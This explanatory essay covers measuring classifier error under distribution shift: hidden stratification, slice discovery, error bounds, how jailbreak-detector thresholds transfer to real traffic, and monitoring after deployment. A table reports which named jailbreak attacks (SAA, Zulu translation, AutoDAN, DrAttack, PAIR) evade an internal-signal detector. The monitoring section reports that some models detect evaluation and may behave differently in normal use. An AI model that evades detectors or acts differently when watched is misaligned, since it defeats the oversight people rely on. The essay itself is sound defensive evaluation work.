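Partial pooling requires a list of groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines groups missing from the list and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of medical images. In a well-known case, some classifiers for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment. They often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

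Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. They turn each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and look for clusters with many errors. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 tests of these methods, each with at least one labelled slice on which the classifier did badly. Their method found the slice in 36% of the tests, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

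Even 36% is probably too optimistic for rare errors. In the tests with rare slices, the slice made up between 1% and 10% of its class, which is at least 100 times as common as 1 in 10,000. The scoring also checked only the ten cases that a method placed most firmly in a slice, so it could succeed without finding the rest. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that classifiers that do badly on a discovered slice often do fine on the complete concept. For instance, a cluster of misclassified red cars might contain only the blurry photographs.

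Some slices may not form a cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produced an image. If those differences cause errors, the network's internal numbers may no longer contain them. A slice's explanation can also be wrong. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *CB-SLICE* that many methods get explanations from a separate language model, which has no access to how the classifier reached its answer. Their alternative avoids this, but works only for classifiers that first predict named concepts and then base their answer on them.

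A search through many slices will also turn up some that look bad only by chance. If an evaluator examines 1,000 slices of 20 cases each and the true error rate is 2% in all of them, about seven slices will still contain three or more errors, an observed rate of at least 15%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by splitting the test cases in half. In one half, they compare error rates inside and outside each candidate slice, and randomly reassign the slice labels many times to see how large a difference chance produces. If a slice's difference exceeds that threshold, the slice must also show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction in the other half.

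On 160 questions about linked tables, the procedure confirmed six patterns, five of which involved longer chains of lookups. The language model failed 65% of the questions with long chains and 7.5% of the others. On samples from two public benchmarks, the procedure confirmed no patterns. This is weak evidence that none exist, because in simulations by Repantis and colleagues with samples this small, a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points passed both steps less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be 36 to 47 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Standard statistical tests did about as well as the random relabelling, so the check on fresh cases seems to be the part worth copying.

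The simulated error rate outside the slice was 40%. When errors are rare, a test of this size would usually contain too few to search for patterns. The filter's team could still search its collection of known misses for patterns, then gather new harmful requests of the suspected type and measure the miss rate on them.

### How much the error rate can rise

Suppose the mix of inputs changes after the test, but the right answer to each input stays the same. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the test distribution, p′(x) its probability in the new one, and z(x) 1 if the classifier is wrong on x and 0 otherwise. If no input becomes more than M times as common, the new error rate is

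e′ = Σ p′(x)z(x) ≤ M · Σ p(x)z(x) = M · e

With M = 100, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 can therefore become 1 in 1,000 if all the errors are on inputs that become 100 times as common. The earlier limit on a slice's error rate, e/q, is a special case, because looking only at a slice with share q makes its inputs 1/q times as common.

Measuring the slices separately usually gives a much better answer. Suppose the filter misses 15% of harmful requests in Portuguese and 4.9% of the others, and Portuguese makes up 1% of harmful requests, so the overall miss rate is 5%. If the Portuguese share rises to 20%, M is 20 and the bound is 100%. But if each group's miss rate stays the same, the new overall rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4.9%, or 6.9%.

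When M is unknown or very large, the evaluator can use the total variation distance between the distributions instead:

TV = ½ Σ |p′(x) − p(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. The inputs that the classifier gets wrong are one such set, so e′ ≤ e + TV, where e is the error rate on the test distribution and e′ is the error rate on the new one. If TV is 1 percentage point, a miss rate of 5% can rise to 6%, which may be acceptable. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 can rise to just over 1%, which is about 1,000 times as high.

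The distance is also hard to bound from above using data. The team could train a second classifier to tell old traffic from new. If that classifier is right 60% of the time on an even mix of the two, the distance is at least 20 points. But if it does no better than guessing, the distance could still be large, because the classifier may not have learned to recognize the difference.

Neither bound gives any information about inputs absent from the test distribution. Such an input had a probability of zero, so M is infinite. The total variation bound still holds, but only because it counts every new input as a possible error. If a new jailbreak accounts for 1% of harmful requests, the bound allows for the filter missing all of them, and the old test can't show whether it does. Forecasts have the same gap when kinds of input are missing. Both bounds also fail if the right answers change, for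 example when a harmless word becomes slang for a drug.

Even an attempt to reproduce the original conditions can change them substantially. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than sampling error could explain. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, so the old tests were still useful for choosing between them.

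### Moving a threshold to new traffic

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how jailbreak detectors' thresholds perform on new traffic. They tested five detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal signals, and a simpler one detects unusual text. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

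The MTK detector compares a prompt's internal representation with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts. On real prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, its false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On a second set of real prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model. A threshold set from only 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. A jump from 5% to 27% implies that the curated and real prompts differ by at least about 22 percentage points in total variation.

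Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to roughly 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. For a simple linear classifier trained on the internal signals, average detection fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Neither threshold gave both the higher detection rates and a 5% false-alarm rate on real prompts, so an evaluator who reported them together would have overstated the detector's performance.

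The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table shows the share of each attack's prompts that MTK detected, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate on real prompts.

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with an optimized suffix (SAA) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
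| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve attacks | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK catches an average of 74% of attacks across twelve methods, but almost none that use SAA. We could expect the same average in deployment only if attackers used all twelve methods equally often instead of switching to SAA.

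The AUROC, a common summary statistic, can be high despite this weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For SAA on Llama-3 it was 0.918, even though nearly all the attacks scored below the threshold. On Llama-2, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of SAA from 11% to 100%. A small shift in harmless traffic that moves the threshold could therefore determine whether the detector catches all of these attacks or hardly any.

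Adding the missing attack to the stored examples helped in some cases. On Llama-3, it raised MTK's detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attacks fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the other attacks fell from 47% to 10%, and detection of SAA also fell. After a change like this, the team has to measure detection of every attack again.

These tests used published attacks whose creators weren't trying to evade the detectors, so adaptive attackers would probably do better. The tests also allowed high false-alarm rates. Even at 1%, which is 20 times the rate in the running example, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average, and a filter handling ten million requests a day would produce 100,000 false alarms.

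### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring replaces assumptions about future traffic with measurements of it, and can reveal behaviour that a test can't. Rao, Keller and colleagues note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that some models have been found to detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in normal use.

False alarms are the easiest errors to monitor because they are all among the flagged requests. The filter in the running example flags about 5,950 requests a day, and the team can estimate the share that are false alarms to within about 3 percentage points by reviewing a random 500. If the false-alarm rate has drifted, the team can reset the threshold using recent traffic.

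Misses are much harder to monitor. Suppose the filter starts receiving 1,000 more harmful requests a day, all using a method it never flags. The miss rate rises from 5% to 52.5%, but the number of flags and the share that are correct stay the same. Only evidence from outside the filter, such as user reports or an audit of the requests it let through, can reveal the change. A daily audit of 20,000 random requests would have an 88% chance of finding at least one miss on the first day. An audit of 1,000 requests a day would take about ten days on average to find one, and by then the filter would have let through about 10,000 harmful requests. The designs for choosing which cases to label can shorten this delay, but not if they rely on scores that wrongly classify the new requests as harmless.

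Frequent checks also produce more false warnings. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false warning will give about 18 a year when nothing has changed. The team therefore needs a stricter limit for each test, which makes real changes slower to detect.

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's open questions. Their report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, so it documents what practitioners find difficult rather than how well any method works. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as use grows, and replacing them with language-model judges brings back the problem of the judge's own mistakes.

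Privacy can also prevent measurement of error rates in small groups. To estimate a miss rate by language or age, someone has to know the users' language or age and read their requests. Companies that build on someone else's model may not have access to the relevant logs, and the model's developer may not know how those companies use it. Incident databases don't replace these measurements, because news coverage strongly affects which incidents get recorded, and the databases rarely include the number of requests needed to turn a count of failures into a rate.
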